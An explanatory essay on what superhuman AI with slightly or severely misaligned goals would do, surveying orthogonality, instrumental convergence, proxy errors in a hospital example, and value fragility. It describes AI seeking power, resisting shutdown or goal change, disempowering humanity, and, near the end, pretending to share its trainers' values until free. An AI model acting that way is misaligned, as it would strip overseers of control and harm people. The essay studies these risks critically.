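# Superhuman AI with Slightly or Severely Misaligned Goals: What the Outcome Would Be

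## Capable AI with the wrong goals: the basic ideas

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system aims at and what the people concerned want or value. It comes in degrees. A photo-sorting program with the wrong aim is a nuisance. The larger worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every task that matters for gaining and using influence. Nobody has built such a system, but philosophers and computer scientists have written for more than twenty years about what one with the wrong goals would do, and the leading AI companies employ researchers to prevent such misalignment.

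*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm with an AI that may work exactly as designed. Misalignment covers harm that comes from the system's own aims despite its makers' good intentions. A dictator's perfectly obedient AI is not misaligned in this sense, but the dictator could still use it to harm others.

### What it means for an AI to have a goal

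Arguments about misalignment don't require an AI to have feelings, ambition or a will to rebel. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, relies on a simpler notion, "aiming". On this account, an AI has a goal when it steers towards a certain kind of outcome under varied conditions, looking for another route if one is blocked. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, aimed at checkmate in the sense that it worked out where each available move might lead and favoured the moves that fitted into a plan ending in checkmate. Karnofsky extends the idea to an AI assistant with a web browser and limited access to a bank account, whose user asks for a great TV at a great price. Its moves are clicks, messages and payments, and they can include lying to the seller.

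Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid with walls to reach a marked square. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no statistically significant difference to how well it did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the square in all 100 runs. These results suggest that the model had the goal of reaching the square. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now served no purpose, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Even in this simple maze, the model is best described as aiming mostly, but not only, at the marked square.

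Behaviour is also limited evidence of a system's goals. A system may fail to achieve its goal because it lacks the skill, and a system with a bad goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model, and could decode a rough map of its own position and the target's from its internal activity. This is some progress, though in a very simple world. The field still has no established method for reliably telling what an AI agent's goals are, so claims about the goals of larger systems rest on inference.

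### Instructions, intentions and values

An AI can match what people want in several ways, and they come apart. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six possible targets for alignment, of which three matter most here. An AI that follows instructions does what the words say. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got it. An AI that follows intentions does what the speaker meant, which takes a good grasp of language and of the customs that fill in what people leave unsaid. An AI that shares values does what it morally ought to do, by the standards of an individual or a society. (Between intentions and values Gabriel places the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and well informed, and their objective interests.)

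Better language skills mostly help close the familiar gap between instructions and intentions. The gap between intentions and values is less obvious. People sometimes form intentions while misinformed or while meaning harm, and an AI that faithfully carries out those intentions will serve people badly or do wrong. Gabriel adds that a very fast system may have to act before anyone can form an intention about the situation. An AI can get by with following intentions if a sensible person directs it continuously, but one that acts for long stretches without direction needs something closer to good values of its own.

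Writers on the subject use "aligned" in different senses. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from a narrow technical sense, in which an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Exact alignment is a demanding standard in any of these senses. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI that placed only slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned. By that test, probably every AI ever built will be misaligned. We therefore learn almost nothing about how dangerous an AI is from knowing only that it is misaligned, and arguments that infer catastrophe from misalignment alone are missing a step.

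### Orthogonality: ability and goals can vary separately

The best-known illustration of a capable AI with a wrong goal is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom meant this as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and made the goal silly so that readers would notice if they were assuming that a very intelligent machine would have sensible goals, or that a harmless-sounding goal would lead to harmless behaviour.

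Bostrom (2012) challenged the assumption of sensible goals in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, not wisdom or good judgement about which ends are worth having. Bostrom allows small exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

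Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, argues that the search for effective plans does not depend on the goal being worthwhile. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would do the necessary research, build the factories and keep themselves fed. Along the way they would have to answer ordinary factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given plan yields. An AI could answer the same questions and act on the answers without any payment, simply because its design makes it choose whatever plan yields the most paperclips.

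Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence could see that paperclips are pointless and still not care, in reply to the objection that it would be too clever to keep pursuing them. A paperclip maximiser might write better ethics papers than any human, but its goal would give it no reason to change that goal, since an AI that stopped valuing paperclips would make fewer of them. Some philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates the one who makes it, which seems to rule this case out. Dung replies that their view concerns what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine declares killing wrong and then turns people into paperclips, these philosophers will conclude that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, but the people will still have been killed.

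A different objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that intelligence and values may not develop separately. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between the two. In living things they develop together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The philosopher Peter Railton has similarly suggested that moral learning may share a root with learning in general. Against this, Dung observes that engineers can already train systems to excel at nearly any numerical reward, such as a video game score. But he leaves open whether just any reward could also produce the broad, real-world competence of a superintelligence. If not, a highly capable AI would be much more likely to have some goals than others.

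The orthogonality thesis would still hold in that case, because it concerns only what is possible. Yudkowsky is explicit that it has no bearing on what human researchers will want to build, and that it allows for kind superintelligences as much as for paperclip maximisers. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. The possibility of bad goals does not make them likely, so estimating their probability requires looking at how people actually make AI systems.

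Bostrom guessed in 2012 that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI than a humanlike set of values. That guess has held up only partly. Developers no longer write goals out by hand, and language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing. Thorstad asked the model GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right reasons. This is good evidence of moral understanding but weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do because, as Dung points out, a system can know the right answer without acting on it.

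### Instrumental convergence: most goals call for resources and survival

Bostrom's other thesis is that very different goals, including harmless-sounding ones, can give an AI reasons to seek the same things. A paperclip maximiser will make no more paperclips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if its design gives survival no value in itself. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence and better technology would let it make more paperclips from the same material, and more material and energy would let it make more still. An AI with the goal of calculating decimals of pi would have the same reasons to seek all of these things.

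Instrumental convergence means that the same few intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. These include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that even an AI with a modest final goal can have reason to acquire resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep recounting them and building better instruments to count them with, as long as the extra checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. People are obstacles to these intermediate goals, even for an AI that isn't hostile to them, because they use land, energy and matter and might try to switch the AI off.

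Bostrom qualifies the thesis. An AI without the technology to turn raw matter into something useful gains little from hoarding matter. One that arrives after its competitors have taken the accessible resources may have nowhere to expand. Other powerful agents also complicate the reasoning in ways he does not claim to understand.

Thorstad challenges a weaker step in the argument, from the claim that power would help an agent reach its goal to the claim that the agent will pursue power. The claim that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. An agent will pursue something useful only if nothing else it values outweighs that usefulness. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

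Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend, within limits, the inference that an AI would seek control because control is useful to it. They argue that an AI far more capable than humanity would lose little and gain a great deal by taking control. This applies above all if its goal is open-ended, like "maximise pleasure", rather than one with a natural stopping point, like "have fun tonight". They consider the argument credible but not established, which seems right. Much depends on what else the AI values. The paperclip maximiser is defined as valuing only paperclips, so it would have little reason not to seek control if control were useful. An AI that cared about most of what people care about, but got one thing wrong, would have many reasons of its own to hold back. The paperclip example doesn't show whether those reasons would be enough.

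### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest public models in December 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that plan, write and run programs, and correct their own mistakes. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) regard the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering as an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. Developers train such a model in two stages. A neural network, a vast array of adjustable numbers, first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. It then attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts the numbers to make whatever scored well more likely. No one writes a goal into the network. Any goals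 it has are a by-product of what the training reinforced, and in Cold Takes Karnofsky shows how this can go wrong. A judge who holds a false belief and marks down a true answer teaches the model to say what judges believe.

Forecasts of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything range from about a year to a few decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the short end. In its "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", one member's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November 2026, the group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, though they add that estimates have fallen swiftly since. The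 researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu once told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI was another three decades away. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. These forecasters define their milestones differently, which accounts for some of the spread, but on any of their dates most people alive today would live to see it.

The goals of such a system could be slightly or severely wrong. The result is clear for the paperclip maximiser, whose plans give no weight to anything people value. It is harder to judge how much would be lost if the goals were nearly right. Bostrom mentioned one such case in 2003, in which a superintelligence might create a world that seems desirable to people today but is a "false utopia", permanently missing something essential to human flourishing. Proponents of value fragility expect even a small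 error in the goals to destroy almost all of the future's potential value. One might instead guess that the loss would be proportional to the error, so that nearly right goals would produce a future nearly as good as it could be.

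## What makes a goal slightly or severely misaligned

People mean several different things by "slightly misaligned", and whether a small error in an AI's goal leads to a small loss depends on which one they mean.

Suppose an AI runs all the hospitals in a city. The people there care about survival, comfort and consent, which means that nobody receives treatment they have freely refused. The true value function is a rule that scores states of the world by how good they are by human standards. In this example, it gives survival, comfort and consent a mark from 0 to 10 each and adds the marks. Nobody could write down such a rule for real hospitals, and the marks below are illustrative. The AI acts on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true value function, and carries out whichever available plan the proxy scores highest. The loss is the true value of the best achievable plan minus the true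 value of the plan the AI carries out.

| Plan | Survival | Comfort | Consent | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ordinary care | 8 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| Treatment by pressure | 9 | 7 | 2 | 18 |
| Compulsory treatment | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| Wards become server rooms | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deliberate harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Seven kinds of error

In the mildest case, the proxy is nearly right about every plan. Suppose its scores are never off by more than one mark. The AI can then overrate its favourite plan by at most one mark and underrate the best plan by at most one, so the plan it chooses is at most two marks worse than the best. With these five plans, it would choose good ordinary care and lose nothing. A small error on every plan guarantees a small loss, but this standard is hard to meet because it covers plans that nobody has thought of yet.

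Developers can't check every plan, so they are more likely to end up with a proxy that is nearly right on average, or on the cases they tested, which guarantees much less. An AI that scores four of the plans perfectly but gives deliberate harm 30 marks will choose deliberate harm. Adding a thousand more plans, all scored perfectly, would cut its average error to about 0.03 marks without changing its choice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. Its scores match the human ones for three of the four settings, but it gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The paper proves that such proxies exist but doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be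 well aligned.

An AI's goal may also leave out something people care about. Neth calls this a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If the hospital AI ignores consent, compulsory treatment gets 17 marks and good ordinary care gets 16, so the AI forces treatment on people and loses 8 marks of true value. If it ignores comfort instead, good ordinary care still wins easily and no value is lost. This is partly luck, because a longer list of plans might include one with perfect survival and consent but constant pain, and an AI that ignored comfort would choose it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models omission in this kind of world, where limited resources force tradeoffs between the things people value.

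A proxy can include everything people care about but weigh the parts differently than people do. Cross and colleagues call this a tradeoff proxy. If the hospital AI gives survival triple weight, it still chooses good ordinary care. Once it gives survival more than five times the weight, it switches to compulsory treatment, and the loss jumps from 0 to 8 marks. With more plans to choose from, the loss could grow more gradually. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant AI that values both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it could give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

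Distorted concepts are harder to spot. Developers often say that they want an AI to be helpful, harmless and honest. An AI might learn slightly distorted versions of these ideas, so that it counts any literally true statement as honest, however misleading, and anything that earns the user's thanks as help. The hospital AI might likewise value consent, and give it the right weight, but have learned that consent means a signed form. Under good ordinary care, signed forms and real consent nearly coincide. Under treatment by pressure, staff frighten patients until they all sign. The AI then gives that plan 10 marks for consent instead of 2, which raises its total to 26, ahead of good ordinary care. The loss is 7 marks, even though nothing is missing from the AI's list.

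The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways errors like this can arise. In goal misspecification, developers or users give the AI an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the AI draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

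An AI whose goal has a reversed sign scores every plan by the negative of the true value function, so it picks deliberate harm and loses all 25 marks. This case is odd because the AI's goal contains a complete and accurate account of what people value. Changing one symbol in a program could in principle cause this error.

Finally, the goal may have nothing to do with people. An AI that only wants to store as many data records as possible will fill the wards with servers, for a loss of 21 marks. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare such cases to people cutting down a rainforest. This is terrible for the animals, but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture. Most people would call both an unrelated goal and a reversed one severely misaligned. Yet the AI that scored four out of five plans perfectly did more damage than the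 one that cared only about data records.

### Distance, frequency and loss

Discussions of misalignment often fail to distinguish between how much two goals differ, how often an AI behaves badly, and how much value is ultimately lost. Any of these can be small while another is large.

The distance between two goals is hard to define. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparing their scores number by number can be badly misleading. If the hospital AI multiplied every mark by a thousand, its scores would be very far from the true ones, but it would rank all the plans in the same order and lose nothing. If someone instead wrote the true values in millionths of a mark and the AI used the same numbers with minus signs, the two sets of scores would be almost identical, but the AI would choose the worst plan. An error of one mark was small earlier only because 25 marks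 separated the best plan from the worst.

Skalse and colleagues therefore standardise the scores before comparing them. They remove differences that never affect which course of action ranks higher, then rescale what remains to a common size. In a given environment, a small distance between the standardised scores guarantees a limited loss. But calculating that distance requires both sets of scores, and nobody has the true set for a whole society.

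How often an AI misbehaves is easier to observe, but it may not show how severely misaligned its goals are. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI distinguishes a system that would seek power in unintended ways on some possible inputs from one that actually receives such inputs. A hospital AI that overrates plans involving deliberate harm could have a spotless record for years if no such plan was ever available to it. An AI that cared only about data records might also behave perfectly for as long as inspectors could replace it. By contrast, Thorstad's green-tea AI might serve unwanted tea with every hospital meal, making thousands of errors a day that do almost no harm.

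Rare errors can still add up, as Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. An AI that makes ten million decisions a day and gets one in a million badly wrong will cause ten serious failures a day.

Developers mostly measure behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately put a model under stress. The company's framework for reporting misalignment tracks unexpected or concerning behaviour. Measuring behaviour is sensible because people can see it, but a falling rate of incidents is weak evidence about what an AI would do with options it has never had.

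An AI with exactly the right goal can also do harm, because it may not know enough. Großmann imagines an AI helping a drug company improve a protein interaction. The work seems harmless until a new disease emerges that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same knowledge could then help someone make a weapon. Großmann concludes that a bad outcome alone doesn't prove an AI is misaligned, and compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

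The size of the loss also doesn't determine whether the AI made things worse. Neth gives an example in which the value of the world is the sum of its happiness and its beauty, and an optimiser pursues only happiness. The resulting world is worth about 4.25, while the best possible one was worth about 6.6. That loss is the same whether the world was worth 6 at the start, in which case the optimiser made it worse, or 4, in which case the optimiser slightly improved it.

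Marklund and colleagues deal with this by adding two reference points between the best case and the worst. The baseline value is what the world would be worth if nobody deployed the AI. The orthogonal value is what it would be worth if its course had nothing to do with human preferences, as if everything people had done to improve it had been undone. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world below the baseline but hardly causes a catastrophe, because how catastrophic an outcome is depends on how far it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. Suppose the city's hospitals would score 20 without the AI, and the server rooms' score of 4 stands in for the orthogonal value. Compulsory treatment, at 17, is then about a fifth of the way down. Deliberate harm falls below the orthogonal value, which fits the idea that a malicious AI would be worse than an indifferent one.

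### Which kind of misalignment is dangerous

Philosophers disagree about whether misalignment is a matter of goals or behaviour. Thorstad collects several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with an AI's objectives. Leonard Dung's broader definition covers an AI's goals, its values or the function it optimises. The AI that wants only data records is misaligned from the start under a definition based on goals, but under one based on behaviour it becomes misaligned when it does something unintended.

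On any of these readings, some misalignment is nearly certain in a complex AI, but it may be as minor as a fondness for green tea. Thorstad therefore suggests two stronger readings that could support the fear of disempowerment, meaning that humans permanently lose control over their future. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", the AI values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing would outweigh disempowerment.

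A goal can differ only slightly from human goals and still be dangerous. Suppose an AI gives human disempowerment minus 1,000 marks, exactly as people do, but also gives a thousandth of a mark to every extra cup of green tea, without limit. If taking control would lead people to drink more than a million extra cups, which a large city could drink in a day, the tea would outweigh the disempowerment. If the AI gave marks only for the first hundred extra cups, the tea could never add more than a tenth of a mark, too little to outweigh disempowerment. Whether this small difference is harmless therefore depends on whether the marks for tea are capped and on how much tea the AI could bring about, so the same goal could be safe in a weak AI but dangerous in a strong one.

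Underweighting only weakens a reason not to take control, so the AI would still need a reason to take it. An AI that gave disempowerment only minus 100 marks would have no overall reason to take control if doing so could gain it at most 50. Rapid swamping is therefore more directly dangerous than underweighting, though an AI would also have to weigh its chances of success.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good grounds to expect either. Thorstad argues that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree needed, and that many involve very simple systems. This criticism is fair, but such examples are also weak evidence that more capable systems will be safe, because a simple agent in a game has no opportunity to disempower anyone.

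### Whose values, and when

The hospital example assumed that the whole city agreed on one set of marks, but real people disagree. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is always relative to someone and a matter of degree. The AI that ignores consent may be slightly better than good ordinary care for a patient who would have agreed to every treatment anyway, but it is a disaster for one who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, so there is no single answer to how misaligned it is.

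Choosing the hospital's owner as the standard doesn't solve this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation that operates it can still lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. Looking for values that everyone shares doesn't help much either. LaCroix argues that the more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they have in common, until only abstractions like justice and welfare are left. Those are too vague to guide a hospital's decisions.

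*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) measures misalignment on an issue as the chance that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. If 60% of the city wants doctors to be able to overrule a refusal of life-saving treatment and 40% doesn't, the chance is 48%. The measure can also account for how much people care, so a clash counts for less when one side is nearly indifferent. No AI could fully match the goals of all the residents when they disagree this much, and even the best compromise would look misaligned to many of them.

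*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies showing that people don't always judge humans and AI systems alike. Patients might accept a decision from a doctor that they would resent from a machine, so "do whatever a good human doctor would do" may not be the right goal to give the AI.

Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Großmann objects that a later version of this idea moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That's true, but it may still be progress, because people who disagree about overruling patients might agree on how the city should decide.

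Whether a goal seems misaligned also depends on which period's values it is compared with. Doctors once commonly hid a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and many people now think this was wrong. An AI that matched the values of that time would seem misaligned today, and one that matched today's values might seem misaligned to people in a hundred years. An alternative is to use values on reflection, meaning the values that people would endorse after ample, well-informed thought. By that standard, an AI could disagree with almost everyone alive and be right. But nobody knows what those values are, or whether different people would end up with the same ones.

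The AI may also change the values by which people judge it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". If the hospital AI gradually persuaded the city that a signature was all consent had ever meant, the gap between its goal and people's values would vanish without any change in the AI. So the standard can't just be whatever people think afterwards. The values people hold beforehand are a reasonable standard for a hospital system next year, but for a superintelligence that might shape the next ten thousand years, the values they would hold on reflection make more sense, provided the AI doesn't steer that reflection.

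## The argument that a small error in values loses almost everything

The view that a nearly right goal could still produce a nearly worthless future comes mainly from *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that steer it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals is his term for, roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals.

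Yudkowsky would be happy with a future that doesn't look human, such as a galaxy of strange beings who trade goods he can't imagine and enjoy things he can't understand. He expects something like that if all goes well. If the link to human values breaks, he expects the future to be dull, like a universe full of paperclips. To people who would rather let the future go its own way, he replies that their taste for variety and surprise is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser doesn't share that value, so nothing in a universe it ran would be working to produce either one.

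Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. The second knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real. It spends the future feeling that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. The third values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

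People want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thinks is a product of human evolution that most possible minds wouldn't share. Trying new things is useful to any intelligent system, but he argues that it is useful only up to a point, so this wouldn't be enough to make every such system get bored as people do. A diner who cared only about eating the best food would try new restaurants until the search stopped being worth the trouble, then go to the best one every night.

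MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) adds an analogy. If you dial nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. Likewise, a goal that is 90% right need not produce 90% of the value. MIRI treats this as a separate thesis from the complexity of human values, which is the claim that even an idealised description of those values would have to be very long. Complexity explains why a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be worthless, but not why a nearly right one would be.

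The phone number analogy explains the fragility thesis but gives little reason to believe it. Phone companies assign numbers so that similar numbers belong to unrelated people. With a street address, one wrong digit in the house number sends a letter to a neighbour, although the wrong country may send it to another continent. The dispute is about whether goals are more like phone numbers or addresses.

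### The premises

To get from these examples to a prediction about superintelligence, one needs roughly the following premises:

1. Human values are complex, with many parts that matter separately.
2. The AI's values will differ from them at least slightly.
3. The AI will optimise intensely, searching a huge range of possible futures for the one that best fits its values.
4. Intense optimisation separates goals that agree in ordinary cases.
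5. Once the goals have separated, the future that is best by the AI's values is worth very little by human ones.

If all five are true, a small error loses nearly everything. Whether a superintelligence would optimise that hard is a large, separate question, and for now the simplest assumption is that it would.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that optimisation separates similar goals. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith quotes an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, it doesn't matter which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland, because they all follow the same route. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad under nearly all moral theories, because people developed them to fit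 the same familiar cases. Alexander suggests that if people took these theories to extremes, a utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats, while a religious believer might have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Carlsmith also reconstructs a more general argument, based on what researchers call "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Suppose the AI's values and the true value function agree fairly well over the limited range of situations people have experienced. A superintelligence searches a far larger range, where nothing keeps the two in agreement. Even the highest possible score by the AI's values would then be no evidence of a future's true value. You should expect such a future to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth approximately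 nothing. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, and says someone would need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

An AI's goal can diverge from what people value to different degrees. Suppose a city hires as its doctor whichever of a million applicants got the highest mark in a medical exam. That person probably isn't the best doctor of the million, but is very likely much better than a random applicant, because the exam is less accurate at the top but still measures some skill. Now suppose that a few applicants bought the answers. The highest mark probably belongs to one of them, and is almost no evidence of skill. Nearly everything is lost only if the AI's goal fails like the exam with leaked answers. There must be a way to score extremely well without producing what people value, and the AI must find it. A wider search makes that more likely, but the argument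 doesn't show that every slightly wrong goal leaves such a loophole. Mathematical models can help show when this happens.

The last premise also depends on whose values set the standard. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could consider a universe of paperclips close to ideal, since paperclips don't suffer. Value fragility is a much bigger worry for people who want the future to contain particular good things, because most arrangements of matter don't contain them.

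### Whether reflection would remove the difference

An AI might think about its initial values, notice contradictions and revise them, as people do. So a small initial error could disappear before the AI did anything drastic, or it could grow.

Value fragility is the claim that if two agents' values differ even slightly after reflection, a future optimised intensely for one will be worth little to the other. A separate claim is that agents who start with slightly different values will still disagree after reflecting. People often confuse the two claims, but either can be true without the other.

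A small difference between two parties' initial values leads one to create a future that is nearly worthless to the other only if value is fragile and reflection doesn't converge. If value is fragile but reflection converges, an AI might begin with a slightly odd idea of friendship, think it over for a long time, and arrive at the same values that people would reach. Nothing would be lost, even though a tiny difference at the end would have been a disaster. If reflection doesn't converge but value isn't fragile, one person might want a galaxy of great cities after centuries of thought and another a galaxy of gardens, yet each would be delighted to live in the other's galaxy.

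Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, doubt that an AI's reflection would lead to the same values as human reflection. Carlsmith quotes Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of crude, interconnected parts, so that their final goals will depend on the details of how they sort themselves out. Yudkowsky argues that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An AI that wrongly believes a bridge will hold finds out when the bridge collapses, but one that cares about the wrong thing may never encounter evidence against its goal, because a goal isn't a prediction that events can prove wrong.

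Yet MIRI itself placed some hope in reflection. It proposed "indirect normativity", Bostrom's term for having an AI work out people's values on reflection instead of giving it a list of good ideas. MIRI would still hope for about equally good results from two projects that both did this correctly, even if one had researchers who were 20% nicer and kinder. It also describes building a safe AI as more like passing a threshold than adding one 10% improvement after another. So MIRI doesn't think that every small difference is fatal. A small difference between the researchers matters little if the AI's reflection removes it, but a small error in the instructions for reflecting could affect everything that follows.

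### What kind of error machine learning makes

Few people dispute that human values are complex. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses shopping as an example. Someone buying an ordinary product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and environmental impact, how much space it takes up and whether the seller deserves support. Even with a fixed list of 24 such criteria, nobody could say exactly how well a product meets each one or how to weigh them against each other. People also aren't aware of most of the values they rely on, so they can't write them down. But language models can still learn many of these values from human writing.

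Yudkowsky's examples all involve leaving something out. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace objects that this is a strange meaning of "fragile". She compares human values to human faces. A face without a nose no longer looks normal, so one could call faces fragile too. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as an adult listing human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace guesses that listing values this way was closer to the plan for building AI in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the plan had changed.

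A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to miss one part completely. Grace can't think of a slight difference of this kind that would be catastrophic. She considers an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, and one that values satisfaction a tiny bit too much relative to joy. MIRI comes closer to such a case with an imagined alien species that shares almost all human values but gets bored much less easily. The aliens might spend most of their computing power replaying one wonderful experience with slightly different pixel colours. But MIRI describes their boredom as "much lower", not slightly lower, and doesn't say how much lower it would have to be to lead to this outcome.

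A common reply to Grace is that generating a normal face is the wrong test. Searching for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest can produce meaningless patterns that no person would call a face. A superintelligence that wanted to create a good world would likewise search for the world that scored highest by its own standard, not a typical good one. On this view, an AI can know what a normal good life looks like and still prefer something grotesque.

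Defenders of Grace's position answer that a sensible agent doesn't choose its plans like that. Someone who wants a good friend doesn't look for whatever would trigger their sense of friendliness most strongly, and would be alarmed to learn that a drug could do it. This is plausible for people, but it is less clear that it would be true of an AI whose training rewarded it for finding whatever scored highest. The face-recognition example shows that such a search can go very wrong even when a program handles ordinary photographs well.

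Another difference between faces and values is that people can easily tell when a program has drawn a bad face, but are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan or an unfamiliar society would be good. If some of the examples people approve of are terrible, a program can learn from them faithfully and still get the wrong values. Grace's analogy still weakens the argument considerably, because it gives a good reason to doubt that an AI trained on enormous amounts of human writing would simply lack boredom. But it doesn't show that an AI's slightly distorted version of boredom would survive an intense search for the best possible future.

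Grace also concedes that her optimism about small errors assumes that training gives the AI roughly the intended values. An AI might instead understand what its trainers want and pretend to share their values until it is free to pursue its own. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and arguments about small errors would not apply.

### Fragile to what?

Value fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when an agent's goals change in a certain way, given what the agent can do and what happens around it. It depends on the kind of change, just as a wine glass is fragile if you drop it but not if you put it in the sun. Two people can therefore agree about every fact and still argue about whether "value is fragile", because one imagines a component missing from the goals of an all-powerful maximiser and the other imagines a slight distortion in the goals of a system that people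 can repair.

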